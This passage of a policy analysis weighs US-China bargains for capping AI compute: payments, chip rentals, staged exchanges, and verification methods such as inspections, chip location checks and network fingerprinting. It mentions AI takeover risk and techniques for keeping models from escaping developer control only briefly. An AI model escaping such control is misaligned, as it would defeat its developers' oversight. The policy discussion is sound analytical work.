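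Forethought doubts that China would carry out this threat. Suppose the United States cheated in 2040. Each country would also have some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in the old proportions of 80 to 8. If China destroyed the American data centers and lost its own, its compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth, so it would do better to join the race. Friedman adds that vulnerable data centers could tempt a frightened government to strike first, and that Canada and Mongolia might not agree to host them.

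If the agreement collapsed and nobody carried out the threat, China would enter the new race with far more compute and every published American algorithm. Americans who oppose caps already fear that China would keep its gains after a collapse, and Plan A would make those gains much larger. Forethought is still sympathetic to the plan because it thinks the lower risk of an AI takeover outweighs the added risk of Chinese dominance. As an alternative, it suggests stopping compute growth and letting software improve slowly, which would leave less hardware for anyone to seize if the deal failed.

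### How large would a payment have to be?

A smaller bargain would fix the two countries' compute at an unequal ratio and compensate China for accepting it. As before, suppose the two countries divide benefits worth 100 a year, the leader gets 80 while it is far ahead, and competing costs each country 5 a year. Suppose also that China expects its chip industry to raise China's share of the benefits from 20 to 35 if the race continues.

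| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Race, after China's share grows | 65 − 5 = 60 | 35 − 5 = 30 |
| Freeze, no payment | 80 | 20 |
| Freeze, with the United States paying 15 | 65 | 35 |

China would reject the freeze without a payment, because it expects 30 from racing. Any payment between 10 and 20 a year, such as 15, would leave both countries better off than a race.

The payment must at least cover the share China gives up, minus what it saves by not competing. The faster China expects to catch up, the more it will ask for. If it expected to reach a share of 50, the payment would have to be at least 25, which an American president would find much harder to defend.

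This bargain avoids the commitment problem of an equal ceiling, under which the follower would have to pay after it had caught up. Under a freeze, the leader pays each year, and if it stops, the follower can resume building chips. That threat works only if China keeps its chip factories in good condition, so Beijing would probably insist that export controls not weaken them during the freeze.

The example treats the payment as harmless, like money China spends on pensions. Realistic forms of payment differ in how easily Washington could stop them and how much they would strengthen China.

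| Payment | Who moves first | Can the giver stop it? | Does it shift the balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | United States | Only future deliveries | Yes, for years |
| Selling chipmaking machines | United States | Only parts and servicing | Yes, more than anything else |
| Renting out chips in other countries | United States | Yes, within hours | Only while the rental lasts |
| Online access to models | United States | Yes, but China keeps what it copied | Somewhat |
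| Publishing algorithms | Both together | No | Yes, it removes much of the American lead |
| A yearly share of AI income | United States | Yes, each year | Slowly |
| Letting China inspect American sites | United States | Yes, but inspectors remember what they saw | Depends on what they can see |

### Chips, models and money

Chip sales are the most obvious thing Washington could offer in a bargain, because it already controls them. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, takes from the political scientist William Norris three conditions for economic pressure to work. The country applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have no other supplier, and the demand must be small enough for the target to concede. The essay uses these conditions to explain why a decade of American tariffs and export controls did not achieve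 more. They also help to judge an offer of chips, since a promise to sell works only if the buyer wants the goods more than it minds the terms.

Chip sales only partly meet these conditions. No other supplier could replace Nvidia in China soon, because Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power. But Nvidia also wants the sales, and China controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earths, according to the essay, so Beijing can apply pressure of its own. The biggest problem is the demand, because accepting a permanent limit on compute in return for foreign chips would require China to give up self-sufficiency, which the Communist Party has treated as a national goal since 2020.

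Beijing has already held up licensed H200s in Hong Kong, showing how little it values such chips when they slow its own industry. It also has reason to doubt that the supply would last, since Washington has reversed its policy on these sales before. Chinese leaders would probably prefer chipmaking machines, which would let them do without American suppliers. Those machines would also be the riskiest concession for Washington, because it could never fully take them back.

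Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia loses access to them as soon as the data center cuts off its account, though it keeps any model it has already trained.

Washington could also allow Chinese companies to use the best American models over the internet. This would give China some of the economic benefits of AI without the chips or the model weights, but it would make distillation easier. Limiting how many answers each customer can buy would slow this copying but make the access less valuable to China.

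A share of the income from AI would be simpler to measure. Supporters of Plan A expect so much growth that there would be plenty to share. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks world output could double every year even during the slowdown. Someone who expects AI to add one or two percentage points to growth will expect far less income to share.

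Very rapid growth would also upset the balance. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing 150 percent a year and a Chinese economy growing 100 percent. The ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would rise by 25 percent a year, and about ninefold over ten years. Plan A therefore has to limit AI-driven growth as well as AI itself, by confining that growth to special zones that all the parties monitor. A yearly payment that kept the two countries' growth rates closer together would achieve part of the same goal through a simpler arrangement, but Congress would have to vote for it.

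### Technology in return for safety limits

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager have proposed an "IAEA solution", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. A country that leads in a dangerous technology shares some of its knowledge with countries that are behind, and in return they accept limits on dangerous uses. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections by the agency. The treaty also recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed members that had this technology to help them.

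Supplying technology for peaceful use can go wrong, as it did with India. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. The suppliers could not take back the plutonium or the knowledge.

American fuel for India's power station at Tarapur was a different kind of benefit, because the station needed regular deliveries. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States passed a law that led it to cut off the fuel, and France took over as supplier in 1982. The case shows that the power to withhold a benefit is worth much less once the recipient can buy the same thing elsewhere. It does not show that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed, because India never joined the treaty.

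The safest AI knowledge to share would be methods that make a model more reliable without making it more capable. These might include tests for dangerous abilities and techniques for keeping a model from escaping its developer's control. Sharing them would benefit the United States even if China gave nothing in return, because an accident in a Chinese data center could harm Americans too. But China would know that the United States wanted to share them anyway, so it would have little reason to accept a limit on compute in exchange.

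Knowledge about how to train better models would be worth more to China, but Washington could not take it back. Sharing it would also narrow the lead that the United States was trying to protect. The IAEA solution works best when the useful part of a technology is easy to separate from the dangerous part, which is rarely true of AI models.

### When the follower inspects the leader

In exchange for accepting unequal limits, China could also receive the right to inspect American data centers. It would admit few inspectors itself at first, and might receive some economic benefits as well. Such uneven inspection suits a limit that only the United States has enough computing power to break.

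If the two countries banned training runs above 10^27 operations, most of the risk of a breach would be on the American side for as long as American developers had far more computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 850,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. If it could put all of them into one run at 40 percent of their rated speed, it would reach the limit in about 34 days. Huawei's data center at Horinger, with about 81,000, would need almost a year. Washington could watch large Chinese sites by satellite, and the agreement could give it the right to inspect once any Chinese developer controlled, say, 400,000 H100-equivalents.

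Beijing would gain assurance that the United States was not racing ahead in secret, without exposing smuggled chips or military customers while China was weakest. Washington would get China to accept the limit before China was able to break it. But China might refuse inspectors when its turn came. The United States could then stop its own inspections and any payments, but China would already have inspected American sites for several years. China might also try to appear to stay below the trigger by spreading its chips among companies that secretly worked together.

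One-sided inspections have been tried before. After the First World War the Allies supervised Germany's disarmament, and Coe and Vaynman report that both Britain and France thought this worked while it lasted. But Germany had lost the war and had no choice. President Johnson set a better precedent in 1967, when he decided to open American civilian nuclear plants to IAEA inspectors even though the treaty then under negotiation would not require it. Countries such as West Germany had complained that inspections would burden their industries but not American ones. Johnson excluded sites of direct importance to national security.

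The same exception would be harder to define for AI, because the companies that train the best models also work for the American military. Washington would worry about theft of model weights, so it would probably offer only inspections that counted chips or measured how long a training run lasted. Trump's view that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up" suggests this bargain has no chance at present. It might appeal to an administration that had already decided to limit its own companies and wanted something from China in return.

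### An exchange in small steps

Friedman thinks a realistic agreement would begin with narrow duties, limited inspections, reversible concessions and perhaps conditional relief from export controls. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 20, and the leader would let the follower use 10 of its units in return for openness. If the leader sold all 10 at once, the ratio would fall from 5:1 to 3:1, and if the chips lasted five years, the follower would have 600 unit-months of computing whatever it did next.

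Renting them out in stages would put much less at risk. In the plan below, the United States moves first each quarter, and China has until the end of the quarter to do its part.

| Quarter | United States rents out | China's step | Unit-months lost if China defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 units | Lists its largest civilian data centers | 6 |
| 2 | 4 units | Announces large training runs in advance | 12 |
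| 3 | 6 units | Declares how many chips one site has | 18 |
| 4 | 8 units | Lets inspectors count sealed racks at that site | 24 |
| 5 onward | 10 units | Allows the same count at all listed sites | 30 each quarter |

If China took the first rental and gave nothing, the United States would lose a hundredth of what it would have risked by selling the chips. Even if China defaulted in the fifth quarter, the loss would be only a twentieth of that risk. The United States should move first because it can switch off a rental, while China can't take back information. China would start by disclosing facts that satellites mostly show already, then move to facts that would hurt more if Washington misused them. American companies would make the same disclosures about their own sites, so that China wasn't the only country doing so.

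China also needs a reason to keep complying. Suppose that from the fifth quarter the rental is worth 10 a quarter to China, and the exposure from inspections does harm it values at 6, so cooperating brings a net benefit of 4 a quarter. If China took the rental but shut out the inspectors, it would avoid the harm of 6 once and lose the benefit of 4 in every later quarter. It therefore does better to comply if it expects at least two more quarters of the deal. The agreement should have no fixed final quarter, because China would lose no future benefits by cheating in a quarter it knew was the last.

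The United States could also default by stopping the rentals once it had learned what it wanted. China would then have given away a list of sites and some chip counts, which might help Washington tighten its controls. To limit this risk, the plan leaves serial numbers and customers' names out of China's declarations. An American promise not to prosecute dealers based on those declarations would add protection, but a later president or Congress might not honor it.

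A similar exchange with North Korea lasted about eight years. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program, and the United States and its partners agreed to supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and build two power reactors. The key reactor parts were to arrive only after inspectors had accounted for North Korea's past nuclear work. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Delivering the aid in stages protected the suppliers fairly well, since North Korea never received the reactors, but it did not keep North Korea in the deal and could not undo the progress the secret program had made.

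Washington already has the legal means to try the first quarter of this plan. Under its November 2026 licensing rule for foreign data centers, the Commerce Department could approve a modest amount of rented compute for three months and renew it if China published its list of large buildings. Beijing would probably complain that the United States was demanding something in return for compute that Chinese companies had used freely until November. But publishing the list would be a small concession, and Beijing's reply would show whether it was willing to trade information for compute at all.

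## Can limits be checked without exposing the country with less compute?

Some limits can be checked without exposing China, but the methods that would reveal the least are also the least developed. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site today, but the count would reveal much of what China wants to hide. There are designs and small pilots for equipment that would show the United States only whether China had kept a limit. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles in the 1980s and solved it by restricting what inspectors could see.

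### What the INF Treaty let inspectors see

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles (889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range) and the United States destroyed 846 (677 and 169), according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington. The Soviet military supported the treaty because the American missiles could reach Soviet targets very quickly.

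In March 1987 Washington proposed inspections at "any time and place", and to the Americans' surprise, Moscow accepted. Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in the United States, and Washington soon retreated from its own plan. The plan had also become unmanageable. In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), a member of the American team recalls that whenever they closed one loophole they found another.

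Washington offered a narrower plan in August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, its officials said a complete ban would be easier to police than the earlier idea of letting each side keep 100 warheads. If each country may keep some missiles, inspectors have to count them all, but under a ban a single missile proves a violation. The final treaty limited inspectors to listed sites and let each country monitor the gate of one missile factory in the other.

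The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, was difficult to monitor because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a newer long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters, according to a history from the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans built an X-ray machine called CargoScan to tell the missiles apart. Inspectors needed to detect that 20-centimeter difference but didn't need to learn how the SS-25 worked.

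The Soviet government still worried about CargoScan. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* reports that the two governments agreed on equipment and procedures in December 1989, but that a missile left the plant in March 1990 during a dispute over whether the machine was ready. Secretary of State James Baker protested in person. Technicians then made changes that resolved the Soviet concerns without weakening the check, and CargoScan was running by the end of the month.

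The treaty suggests that inspections should be designed to show whether a country is complying and nothing more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly says that an ideal check on AI would show that a country was following the rules while keeping both countries' most important secrets secure. This is easier when inspectors have a yes-or-no question to answer, such as whether a site trained a model above the limit. Answering that question does not require a count of China's chips.

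### What each method proves and reveals

The table compares the main methods for checking limits on compute. Most of the readiness estimates come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 mechanisms.

| Method | What it can prove | What else it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power estimates | A large site exists and is running | Little that China could hide anyway | Usable now |
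| Chip-sale records | Who received foreign-made chips | Customers and dealers | Usable now |
| Declarations | Nothing alone, but they give inspectors a claim to test | Whatever the country lists | Usable now |
| Counts at a site | The declared chips are there | The number and type of chips, and the layout | Usable now |
| Sensors on data-center networks | The site's work matches its records | Very little, if the design works | Designs and small pilots |
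| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where a chip is | Where smuggled chips went | About a year |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Depends on what the chip reports | Roughly 5 to 8 years |

Power use is only a rough indication of whether a site is training AI, because climate simulations can draw as much electricity. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

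Sale records cover American companies much better than Chinese ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has traced about 78 percent of the world's AI chips to specific companies and another 6 percent to China as a whole. Records are also easy to forge, and they get harder to follow each time a dealer resells a chip.

China could declare all its sites without revealing them all at once. It would list the sites, add random digits to each entry, and publish a "hash" of each one, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The random digits would prevent anyone from working out an entry from its hash. China could then disclose one site at a time, and the United States could confirm that each was on the original list. This would suit an exchange in small steps, but it wouldn't show whether China had left a site off the list.

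Counting chips at a site needs no new technology, but an inspector can be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and using fake servers to hide it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the fake servers carried copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. The paper recommends testing whether the machines work. That would make cheating harder, but American inspectors would also learn more about Chinese hardware.

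Three surveys agree that the less revealing methods are the least ready:

- Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that most methods need years of research. They add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.
- Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think six largely independent kinds of checking could eventually work. They expect the ones that rely on chips, network equipment or sensors to remain easy to evade until there is substantial progress.
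- Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips, are among the least mature.

Physical access exposes China in the same way that makes inspections unattractive to it. An agreement reached before verification technology matures would therefore place a heavier burden on China, which has less compute, than on the United States.

Baker and colleagues think that interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers would be the easiest methods to introduce. These would reveal whatever employees chose to say, and a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to Americans would risk prosecution for spying.

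### Why China distrusts features built into chips

A chip can help prove its location by answering a coded message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow the location to a region. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

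This location check reveals nothing about who uses the chip or what it computes. But it relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could respond to the check from somewhere else. The check would also help the US government find smuggled chips, which is why American politicians want it. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. The White House's AI plan that July also recommended exploring such checks.

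On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", or hidden ways to access or control a device, in its slower H20 chips. The regulator pointed to the American calls for location tracking and claimed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors, and its security chief argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. The regulator published no technical evidence for its claim.

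Beijing may have had other motives, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy fewer American chips. But its suspicion is plausible, because some American proposals would not only locate chips but also disable any found in the wrong country. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that under Plan A, either government could eventually halt the other's chips. Under an American export rule, only Washington would have that power.

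A treaty could require chips to report their location without letting Washington control whether they run. A chip that only responds to location checks gives Washington less power than one that needs regular American permission to run. Beijing would still have to trust that the chip did nothing else, which is very hard to prove for a processor with billions of transistors.

### Checking a site without counting its chips

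Sensors on network cables avoid some of this problem, because neither country has to trust the other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device placed on the cables that connect a data center to the outside. The device sends the other country a fingerprint of everything that passes through, while the operator keeps the data. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can confirm that only fingerprints are leaving.

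*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) extends this into a full system for rival countries. It would fit existing data centers and check random samples of their work in a sealed room. The simplified, hypothetical version below shows how such a system could hide a site's chip count.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and a Chinese site has 20,000 H100-equivalents, a number Beijing wants to keep secret. At 40 percent of its rated speed, each chip performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. A banned run would therefore take at least 69 million of the 175 million chip-hours the site can supply in a year.

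1. Sensors on the cables between servers send the Americans one fingerprint for each chip-hour of work. They add blanks to bring the year's total to 400 million, which would fit any site with up to about 46,000 chips.
2. The operator keeps the full records. Each training record identifies the model before and after that hour's work, so that someone with all the records can trace the model back to its start.
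3. At the end of the year, the Americans pick 3,200 fingerprints at random, and the operator brings the matching records into the sealed room.
4. Computers in the room repeat the sampled work, trace any model back to its start and add up the operations. Only the word "pass" or "fail" leaves the room.

The banned run would fill at least 17 percent of the 400 million records. If the operator mislabeled all of the run's records, a random sample of 50 would miss the run only about once in 14,000 tries. A cleverer operator would stop just below the limit, pretend to start a new model, and secretly continue training the old one. Only the records after the false start would reveal this, so the sample has to be larger to catch it.

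Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 randomly chosen records has a 96 percent chance of finding misreporting that affects one record in a thousand. At this site, one record in a thousand amounts to 400,000 chip-hours, so an operator who exceeded the limit by 0.6 percent would probably be caught. Repeating 3,200 chip-hours of work would take only about 0.002 percent of the site's yearly capacity. The users' names and the content of their work would stay in the room.

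The example has weaknesses. Anyone installing the sensors would see roughly how big the site was, so the blanks would hide only the exact number of chips. Inspectors would also have to make sure no server was running without a sensor. And repeating a calculation on AI chips doesn't always give the same result, so an honest site could fail the check. Cankaya proposes that the two countries agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, and warns against treating ambiguous signs as proof, citing the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons.

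A simpler check could cover sites whose operators say they only run finished models. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with connections between groups too slow for ordinary training but fast enough to send answers to users. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 128 H100s would need about 62 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Inspectors could check the connections without learning who used the site. However, developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

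None of this is ready for a treaty. Cankaya and colleagues think a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes a pilot on one rack of H200s. Monitoring one rack in a cooperative setting is much easier than monitoring a large data center whose owner may be trying to cheat. In Gan's model, cheaper monitoring would help an agreement last longer. Cankaya and colleagues want the equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth.

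### Who would build and run the checks?

Neither country would trust the other to build the equipment in the sealed room. China would fear that it leaked secrets, and the United States would fear that it always reported a pass. American, Russian and IAEA experts had the same problem between 1996 and 2002, when they tried to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons without revealing the weapons' design. They developed prototypes that showed only a red or green light, but the governments never put them into use.

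The two countries could design the equipment together and inspect each other's factories as they made it. But Cankaya and colleagues cite research showing that no available test can rule out a hidden flaw that a capable government has put in an advanced chip.

Cankaya's solution is for each country to bring computers it trusts. Both sets repeat the same work, and their answers are compared in the room. A rigged American computer would give a different answer from the Chinese one, and neither could send anything out except through a channel that both countries monitor. The Oxford survey *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) recommends a similar approach that combines simple devices in ordinary data centers with one special data center that both countries have verified.

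People would still have to check the building and its wiring, but they could work for a third party. The usual model is the IAEA, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's methods might suit AI. An international inspector could count every chip in a building and tell Washington only that the site had passed. China would then reveal the number to a few inspectors instead of to the government that controls its chip supply.

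Beijing would question whether those inspectors also worked for an intelligence agency, given the CIA's record in Iraq. A country may also suspect an international body of bias. Iran accused the IAEA of bias after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and suspended cooperation the following month. Cankaya suggests using teams of inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. This would make secret copying harder, but it wouldn't stop inspectors from remembering what they saw.

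The two governments disagree about global governance, so they would probably disagree about which body should check the limits. A joint agency might suit both better. Brazil and Argentina set one up in 1991, and it sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear plants. But neither country was trying to cut off the other's supply of nuclear technology, so each had less to fear from the other's inspectors than China would from American ones.

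### Hidden sites, older chips and Chinese factories

Even a perfect check of declared sites would miss undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that size, a data center's cooling equipment starts to look like a hospital's or supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if a government actively hid it.

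Whether a hidden site matters depends on the limit. The table assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips is a minor problem for a training limit of 10^27 operations but a serious one for the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft. As algorithms improve, dangerous models take less computing to train, so negotiators have to keep lowering the limit, which makes hidden sites a bigger problem. Several small hidden sites could also work together on one training run.

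Older chips are a problem for any plan that relies on new features. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough chips with meters would take another four years to spread. If work began now, these chips would become common between about 2032 and 2034. Many chips already in China came through smugglers or from Huawei, and Washington could not count on their owners to install new software. Network sensors could cover older chips, but only at sites that China declared.

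Chinese chip production is the most serious gap in checking a cap on China's total compute. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track nearly all new chips because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. That reasoning works for chips that depend on those companies, but it leaves out chips that Huawei makes in China. As Chinese memory production grows, more of the country's supply will fall outside foreign records. Ansari likewise warns that a few manufacturers may stop dominating the industry before the technology for checking chips is ready.

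Inspectors could stand at the gates of Chinese chip factories, as Americans did at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. A full count of the chips leaving would reveal Huawei's output. A sealed counter could instead report only whether the year's production had passed an agreed number. The counter would be simple, but the United States would also need to know that China had no other chip factories.
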